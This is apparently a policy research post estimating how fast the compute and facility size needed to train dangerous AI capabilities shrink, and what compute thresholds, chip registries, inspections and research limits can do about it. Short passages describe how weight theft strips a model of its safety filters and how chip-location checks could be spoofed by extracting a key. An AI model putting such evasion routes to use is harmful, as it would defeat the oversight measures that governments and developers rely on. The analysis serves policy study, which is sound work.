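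A 2.25-fold saving in five months equals about sevenfold a year. That is within the three- to tenfold range that seems most defensible for GPT-4-class models, and the comparison is unusually well controlled because one company trained both models and tested them in the same way. But five months is a short period to extrapolate from, and the saving disappears if the comparison includes factual recall. DeepSeek acknowledges that V4.1-Flash trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. Help with biological weapons depends on such knowledge more than help with cyberattacks does, so the compute it needs may fall more slowly.

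### The projection

If a capability needs a site of a given size today, and the required size falls by a constant factor each year, the time until it fits in a smaller site is

**years = ln(starting size / target size) / ln(yearly gain)**

Barnett estimates that a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs. The table assumes a starting requirement of 100,000 H100-equivalents and shows how long it would take to fall to three smaller sizes if it shrank by a factor of 3, 10 or 60 each year. A factor of 60 is about the highest published estimate.

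| Target (H100-equivalents) | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 6.3 years | 3.0 | 1.7 |

These figures include only the gain from better methods and data, because H100-equivalents already adjust for chip speed. A site's visibility depends more on its power use, which also falls as chips improve. Computing per watt grows by about 40% a year, so the yearly reduction factor for power is 1.4 times the factor for compute. A threefold reduction in compute becomes a 4.2-fold reduction in power, tenfold becomes 14-fold, and sixtyfold becomes 84-fold.

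The next table applies those rates to the three starting points above. Each cell gives the years until a 90-day run fits, at compute gains of 3, 10 and 60 times a year.

| Starting point | 10 MW | 1 MW | 0.1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's cluster (200 MW) | 2.1 / 1.1 / 0.7 | 3.7 / 2.0 / 1.2 | 5.3 / 2.9 / 1.7 |
| A run of 10^26 FLOP (20 MW) | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 2.1 / 1.1 / 0.7 | 3.7 / 2.0 / 1.2 |
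| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2 MW) | already fits | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 2.1 / 1.1 / 0.7 |

Counting from Astra's release, a model with its abilities would fit in a 10 MW site by autumn 2027 at the tenfold rate and by autumn 2028 at the threefold rate. The evidence for satellite detection does not extend below that size. The model would fit in a 1 MW site by autumn 2028 at the tenfold rate and by spring 2030 at the threefold rate. The sixtyfold rate gives late 2027 for 1 MW, but no completed training run supports a rate that high over several years.

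The starting size matters less than the yearly rate. If OpenAI could have trained Astra on half as many chips, every date in the first row would be six months earlier at the threefold rate and three months earlier at the tenfold rate.

Training for longer also helps less than one might expect. A developer who trains for a year instead of 90 days needs a quarter of the power. At the threefold rate, it could therefore start about a year earlier on a site of the same size and finish about two and a half months sooner. At the tenfold rate, it could start only six months earlier and would finish almost three months later.

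No developer has yet said that a model crossed the automated-research threshold, so the wait estimated here has not begun. According to PC Gamer, there are already plans for 400,000 GPUs. If training the first such model needed all of them, at about 800 MW, training an equally capable model would fit in 1 MW 2.5 to 4.7 years later. The wait would probably be shorter, because a model that can do AI research would itself raise the yearly gain. Barnett points out that it could do so by running, without any new large training run.

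### What could slow the shrinkage

The projection for a GPT-4-class model broke down partly because it ended at runs of about 10^21 FLOP, where many methods stop working well. The projection for an Astra-class model is less exposed to that problem. A run that fits in 1 MW would still use 8×10^24 to 1.4×10^25 FLOP, because part of the reduction in power comes from better chips rather than from using less compute. V4-Pro's run was about that size, and current methods work well at that scale. Even a run that fits in 0.1 MW would use about 10^24 FLOP or more, roughly what Microsoft used for Phi-4.

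Memory is a harder limit for the smallest facilities. A model with V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters needs 19 TB during training, which nearly fills a Vera Rubin rack and so needs well over 0.2 MW. Offloading the optimiser's data would bring the site closer to 0.1 MW but leave little room for anything else. So the 0.1 MW column is doubtful for any capability that needs a model this large, unless someone finds a way to store the same knowledge in fewer parameters.

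Followers also rely on stronger models for some of their training data, but companies restrict access to the capabilities of concern. Astra refuses to write working attacks for software flaws, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users. A follower can still collect examples of a strong model's ordinary coding and reasoning, which probably supply much of the skill a cyberattack needs. But it would have to develop the dangerous skills itself or get past the safeguards.

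Research may be the largest obstacle for a secret project. DeepSeek says it used no new post-training algorithms for V4.1-Flash, and it attributes essentially all the gains from post-training to better and more varied training tasks. It built many of those tasks from the working sessions of its employees and outside partners, especially sessions in which its models had failed. A hidden team would have far fewer users to learn from, though it could still build tasks from public code, as DeepSeek did.

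Reinforcement learning on such tasks needs ordinary servers as well as accelerators. Each practice attempt runs in a sandbox, an isolated software environment where the model can use tools. DeepSeek had millions of sandboxes open at once and could fit about 2,500 on a server, so every million took about 400 servers. At perhaps 1 kW each, 400 servers would draw 0.4 MW, nearly half as much as the accelerators for V4.1-Flash. The servers could be at another site, but someone would have to buy or rent them. A follower without DeepSeek's commercial schedule could run fewer sandboxes for longer.

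These objections are about time and cost, and none implies a minimum facility size well above 1 MW. They make the threefold rate more plausible than the tenfold one for a team working in secret, especially if it cannot rely on other developers to publish their methods.

### Harm from small models

Some misuse already requires no training facility. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) collected scores for more than 5,000 open models on six benchmarks. Over the previous year, the model size needed for an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold. The best score was 52%, so 35% is in the middle of the range. Model size is also an imperfect stand-in for training compute, because developers often train small models on a lot of text.

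Puri then measured how much computing it would take to reproduce each of several real cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images with models under 30 billion parameters. Most cases fit on a single older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple desktop. Ten of Nvidia's V100 chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest estimates.

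The weak point is the assumption that models of that size are good enough, which Puri says is not fully proven. There is some evidence for it, including an experiment Puri cites in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. These harms are serious, but they fall well short of the thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI use. The experiment shows that facility size has stopped mattering for the lower end of misuse, but it gives little indication of when size will stop mattering for the rest.

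Specialised biology models are closer to the capabilities of concern. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, trained a biology model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* and was 100 times smaller. Narrow models like this can need far less compute to train than general ones, so the projection, which starts from general models, may overstate the compute that some biological tasks need.

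But a narrow model predicts something specific, such as what a gene does, and its user has to know what to ask and what to do with the answer. CB-1 is about guiding a person without that expertise through a long process, which general models do well. Narrow models are more relevant to CB-2, where a capable team already exists. Also, the developer of the small model in Anthropic's example had a frontier model to build it with.

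### Training a model and running one

A group that wants a dangerous capability doesn't have to train a model if it can get a copy of one that already has it. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but can run on a few.

Most of V4-Pro's parameters take up four bits each in the released version, so the model is somewhat more than 0.8 TB and fits on four GB300s. But training it takes hundreds of those chips for three months. DeepSeek has published the weights, so anyone who only wants to use V4-Pro does not need a site large enough to train it.

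A hidden site can also do much more by running a model than by training one. Training V4-Pro on 1,000 H100s would take about 11 months. Generating text with it takes about 10^11 FLOP per token. If the chips reached 5% of their 8-bit peak, which is a guess, the cluster would produce about a million tokens a second, enough for 20,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. Agents spend much of their computing on reading, so the real number of copies would be lower. Even 2,000 would be a large workforce for cyberattacks or AI research, although research would also need chips for experiments.

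Weights are easy to move. The best open models are about 1 TB, according to Barnett, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in a little over two hours. Once a copy exists, a government may have no way to prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

Theft would also remove many of the protections. The public Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 have the same weights and differ in the safeguards that Anthropic adds around them, so a thief would have the model without the filters that block biological and cyber requests. Both companies treat this as a serious risk. Anthropic lists security against weight theft among its protections for CB-1, and OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies for Astra-class models.

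### How long defenders have

If open models follow closed ones closely, the capability spreads before small facilities can train it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, measures this lag using an index of cybersecurity tests. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. CAISI found a similar lag of eight months for V4-Pro on general ability.

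If that lag holds for Astra, an open model with similar cyber skills would appear around March or April 2027. At the tenfold rate, that is at least half a year before an Astra-class run would fit in 10 MW and about a year and a half before it would fit in 1 MW. At the threefold rate, the gap for 1 MW is about three years. Defenders against cyberattack are therefore likely to lose their lead when attackers can download a comparable model, before anyone could train one in a facility that small.

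Open models could take longer to catch up this time. Astra's jump over Sol was sudden, and an open model can match an earlier closed one on an index of many tests while still failing the hardest ones. Z.ai and DeepSeek may also lack the chips to match a run on 100,000 GPUs, or may stop publishing their best models. If the lag is longer, the facility projections would matter much more, because anyone who could neither download nor steal the weights would have to train their own model.

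Weaker models already cause concern. CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (August 2026) described researchers' growing worry about cheaper, more efficient models. That October, a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, which some people called "Black October", led Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, to publish *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Lambert thinks the wave is most likely the result of more people and resources going into fixing the internet's software, and he notes that incident responders are strained. He is cautious about treating a large theft at a cryptocurrency exchange as evidence of new harm, since that industry has a long history of hacks.

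Defenders can use the lead time to protect against cyberattack by running the same models on their own software and repairing what they find. An attacker who obtains an Astra-class model in 2028 would face software that defenders had been searching with equal or better models for two years. The danger from a fixed level of cyber skill therefore falls over time, at least for systems whose owners install the repairs. There is no such quick repair for biological weapons. A known pathogen stays as dangerous as it was, so a model that can guide a novice through making one is as much of a concern in a small facility in 2030 as in a large one today.

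## What can rules do as the required facility shrinks?

Rules for large AI models usually apply above a threshold of training compute, such as 10^25 FLOP. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before a run starts, whereas nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. But better methods and data keep reducing the compute that each capability needs, so every year models can reach more capabilities while staying below a fixed threshold.

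If the compute needed falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a run of 10^25 FLOP produces a model as capable as one that originally took

**10^25 × g^t**

A rule that covers training runs above 10^25 FLOP will miss more capable models as the compute needed for a given capability falls. After two years, a developer could stay below the threshold while matching a model that once needed 9×10^25 FLOP if the requirement falls threefold a year, or 10^27 FLOP if it falls tenfold. GPT-6 Astra's training took perhaps 8×10^26 FLOP. The compute needed to train an equally capable model would fall below the threshold after about four years at the threefold rate and just under two at the tenfold rate.

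Models at GPT-4's level can already be trained with less compute than the 10^25 FLOP threshold. GPT-4's training run used about twice the threshold, but DeepSeek-V3 outperformed GPT-4 with a third of it. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training stayed just below the threshold, although post-training may have pushed the total over it.

### Thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act sets two training-compute thresholds. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. A model that took more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong to a higher tier for "systemic risk", and the European Commission can also place models below that threshold in the tier. Developers in the higher tier must also address large-scale harms such as cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control, according to the Commission's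 *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The evaluation unit had 36 staff that July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The rules may also cover models that a company never releases, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, but the Commission would have to know these models exist before it could enforce the rules.

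The higher threshold dates from 2023, and by April 2026 tens of models were about to cross it, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. An internal note from earlier in the year listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities and postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If the Commission raises the threshold to keep up with the leading companies, it will stop covering older capabilities sooner. The other criteria would then matter more, because they could still catch a small but capable model.

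Even the number of models above the threshold is unclear. Tech Jacks Solutions counted 12 notable ones in Epoch AI's database in April 2026, while MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty cites an estimate of about 30 as of 2025. The counts probably differ because the sources accept different compute estimates.

In the United States, an October 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, also uses the 10^26 threshold.

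### Limits in treaty proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four set numerical thresholds. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would ban it above 10^27 FLOP and require licences above 10^25, as would Anthony Aguirre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes the lowest limits.

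The table converts each line into hardware. It assumes that H100s run as fast as DeepSeek's H800s did and that GB300s reach the speed Nvidia measured in a short test, so a real run on GB300s would need about 30% more chips than the table shows. It ignores memory limits.

| Line (FLOP) | Proposed rule | H100s for 90 days | GB300s for 90 days | Power on GB300s (MW) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
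| 10^22 | monitoring (Scher and colleagues) | 4 | 1 | 0.002 | 21 days |
| 10^23 | ban on further training of existing models (Scher and colleagues) | 38 | 8 | 0.02 | 7 months |
| 10^24 | ban (Scher and colleagues) | 380 | 78 | 0.2 | 5.8 years |
| 10^25 | ban (Al Ramiah) or licence (Miotti, Aguirre) | 3,800 | 780 | 1.8 | 58 years |
| 10^27 | ban (Miotti, Aguirre) | 380,000 | 78,000 | 180 | 5,800 years |

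Miotti and Aguirre also limit the speed of a cluster, Miotti to 10^19 FLOP/s and Aguirre to 10^20. If these are 16-bit peak speeds, they correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. At the utilisation DeepSeek achieved, a cluster at Aguirre's limit would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 11 months, and one at Miotti's would need nine years. A tight speed limit therefore makes the total compute limit much harder to break.

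### The agreement with a 10^24 limit

Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty for a coalition that would be led by the United States and China. Their draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Existing models may receive up to 10^23 FLOP of further training. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

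Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 existing models above the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. They chose this threshold because they expect models trained below it with current methods to be safe, and because it leaves some room for methods to improve. The treaty counts either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers cannot lower their count by using shorter number formats.

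The treaty's limit on chips supports the limit on training. Within 120 days, each country would have to house every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Seven GB200s would exceed this chip limit, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A separate limit covers memory. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

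Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their 8-bit peak would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the banned amount of 10^24 FLOP in two years. At DeepSeek's speed, the same runs would take three weeks and almost six years. So someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could easily pass the monitoring threshold but would struggle to reach the banned amount.

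These thresholds also cover less as training becomes more efficient. Microsoft used just under the banned amount of compute to train Phi-4, which beat the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a run at the limit two years from now would match one that takes 9×10^24 FLOP today, close to what DeepSeek-V4-Pro took. Further training of existing models is an even larger gap. DeepSeek transferred R1's reasoning to a 70-billion-parameter Llama with less compute than even the monitoring threshold, and 16 H100s could repeat that training in about 12 days.

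### Lowering the line

To keep covering the same capabilities, a 10^25 threshold would have to fall to 10^24 after about two years at the threefold rate, or one year at the tenfold rate. Changing the number is easy. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the head of the technical agency could lower the thresholds or the permitted cluster size immediately, and the United States and China would then have 30 days to confirm the change. A lower threshold also causes few technical problems inside declared facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors there watch each chip whatever the threshold, and can cut the power if they lose confidence in the other checks.

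Rules are harder to enforce outside those facilities, because small clusters are hard to find and far more people own them. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. If the permitted size fell threefold a year, it would reach a single H100 in two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would reach ordinary computers a year or two after that. If it fell tenfold a year, it would go from 16 H100s to ordinary computers in about two years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

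Scher and Thiergart note that some checks, such as security cameras in a data centre, are much less intrusive than others, such as re-running part of an owner's work to see whether the owner described it accurately. Checks at military sites also raise security problems. Scher and Thiergart expect the danger from AI to outweigh these drawbacks in most cases. Readers who put the risk of catastrophe well below the 10% chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues discuss may reasonably disagree.

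The weakness of compute as a measure also matters more when the threshold is lower. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would have stopped Meta's Llama 3.1-8B but allowed Phi-4, the stronger model. Scher and Thiergart call pre-training compute a "highly imperfect proxy" because danger can also come from post-training or from running a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly but see no way to predict capabilities before training.

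### Tracking chips from the factory

A chip registry works at any cluster size, and it also helps inspectors find the data centres used for AI. According to Scher and Thiergart, more than 80% of data centre electricity goes to work unrelated to AI, so inspectors who started from buildings would spend most of their time on irrelevant sites, including sensitive government ones.

The treaty would track every new AI chip until someone installs it in a declared facility, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy chips, which gives them a reason to join. Chips could also report their own location. Servers in known places send a chip a signal, and the time it takes to reply limits how far away it can be. But an owner who extracts the chip's secret key could have another device answer in its place. Scher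 and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions of such mechanisms are two to five years away.

Tracking new chips does nothing about those already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total, so it would remain even if new production soon dwarfed the old stock, as some people predict. The estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025 could fill about 41,000 clusters of 16. Old chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so the problem shrinks if no new chips escape tracking.

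Inspectors also have to know what registered chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest joining chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could then send out the text it generates but not exchange training data efficiently with other groups. Training methods that need less communication would weaken this check. Koopmanschap and Barten add that as violations require less computing power, a secret factory making simpler chips becomes more feasible, though it would still be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

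### Restricting research

Regulators can adjust compute thresholds and chip limits as training requires less compute, or they can restrict research to slow that decline. Scher and colleagues' treaty would restrict work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. Medical, scientific and other narrow applications would remain unrestricted. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that steady progress would eventually let people train dangerous models on home computers, and that sudden advances could come without warning. By one estimate they cite, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

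Enforcement would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and records of where researchers work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Such a small group would be easier to monitor, but around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a secret project might need only a few of them. A government could not easily prove that it had no classified programme. The ban would also be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

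There are legal doubts as well. The closest American precedent is the rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled whether the rule is constitutional.

A milder policy would cap researchers' compute without restricting their topics. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how many past innovations would have fit under various caps. It covers 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were built on. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP of the experiments in the paper that introduced it and worked out the combined speed of the chips.

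A cap of 8 H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, and so would a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute. The experiments behind the original Transformer took about 4×10^19 FLOP on one eight-chip machine less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. At the speed DeepSeek got from each chip, 16 H100s could repeat them in about two hours. Nine of the innovations needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of computing the same result and did not require full training runs. Some of the nine still needed many chips. Researchers tested ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training data structures across chips, on hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

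Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. His study has several limits:

- **Failed experiments.** Papers report what worked, so the real compute was higher, and a cap might slow research more than the count suggests.
- **Later tests at scale.** An idea that works in a small model often needs a much larger run before a developer will trust it, and many of the papers did not include one.
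- **Coverage.** The list leaves out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google.
- **Adaptation.** Researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and run them for longer, so a cap might slow them less than the count suggests.

The count also treats every innovation as equally important. If the half above the cap produced most of the savings, the cap would matter much more than the count suggests. Caps may also become more effective over time, because the compute used to develop new innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP.

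### Letting capabilities spread and building defences

Heim and Pilz suggest that governments use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to smaller groups to build defences. Governments can also require the leading companies to test for such capabilities, report them and protect the models from theft. This approach does not require anyone to find small clusters or monitor home computers, and one country can begin without a treaty. Growth in the compute used by the largest training runs is also less of a problem, because regulators can raise their threshold to match.

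This approach works only where defence is possible in time, which is doubtful for biological weapons. Heim and Pilz say that governments should act early against such capabilities, including by controlling access to compute, though compute controls would not stop specialised biological models that need little compute. Scher and colleagues add that even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the tools before defenders finish the repairs. Open models that catch up with the leaders within months shorten the lead further.

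### Losing the option to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett argues that governments should protect their ability to restrain AI even if they see no reason to use it yet. Restraint would need training thresholds, registered chips, inspections and limits on research, and he lists 15 developments that could make these fail. He rates four as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and governments' refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips into many hands. Five would be almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

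He also argues that nobody would notice when restraint became impossible, because governments do not know how many untracked chips are too many and developers do not know what a model can do until they have trained it. He therefore recommends that governments act early by recording where chips are, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, funding ways to monitor chips, requiring developers to report capabilities, and beginning talks between the United States and China. He would also steer small buyers towards renting chips from cloud companies.

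How quickly the window closes depends on the yearly rate of progress. At DeepSeek's speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.7×10^23 FLOP in a year. If so small a cluster had enough memory, a run like GPT-6 Astra's would shrink to that size after 3.7 years (2030) at the tenfold rate and 7.7 years (2034) at the threefold rate. The four-year gap is large enough to justify quite different policies.

One objection is that the need to act before a deadline nobody can see would justify acting now at any date, and gives no way to tell whether the deadline has already passed. The argument is stronger for cheap, reversible steps, such as a chip registry, than for research bans. Barnett accepts that the measures would be less useful to governments satisfied with liability rules or company reports.

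Preparing for restraint also has drawbacks. Steering small buyers to the cloud would give a few large companies more control over who can do AI research. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse centralised chips and records of researchers' work, although they think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. Barnett adds that states expecting a future ban might stockpile chips before it starts. A government that announced its plans too early could therefore increase the number of chips it later had to find.
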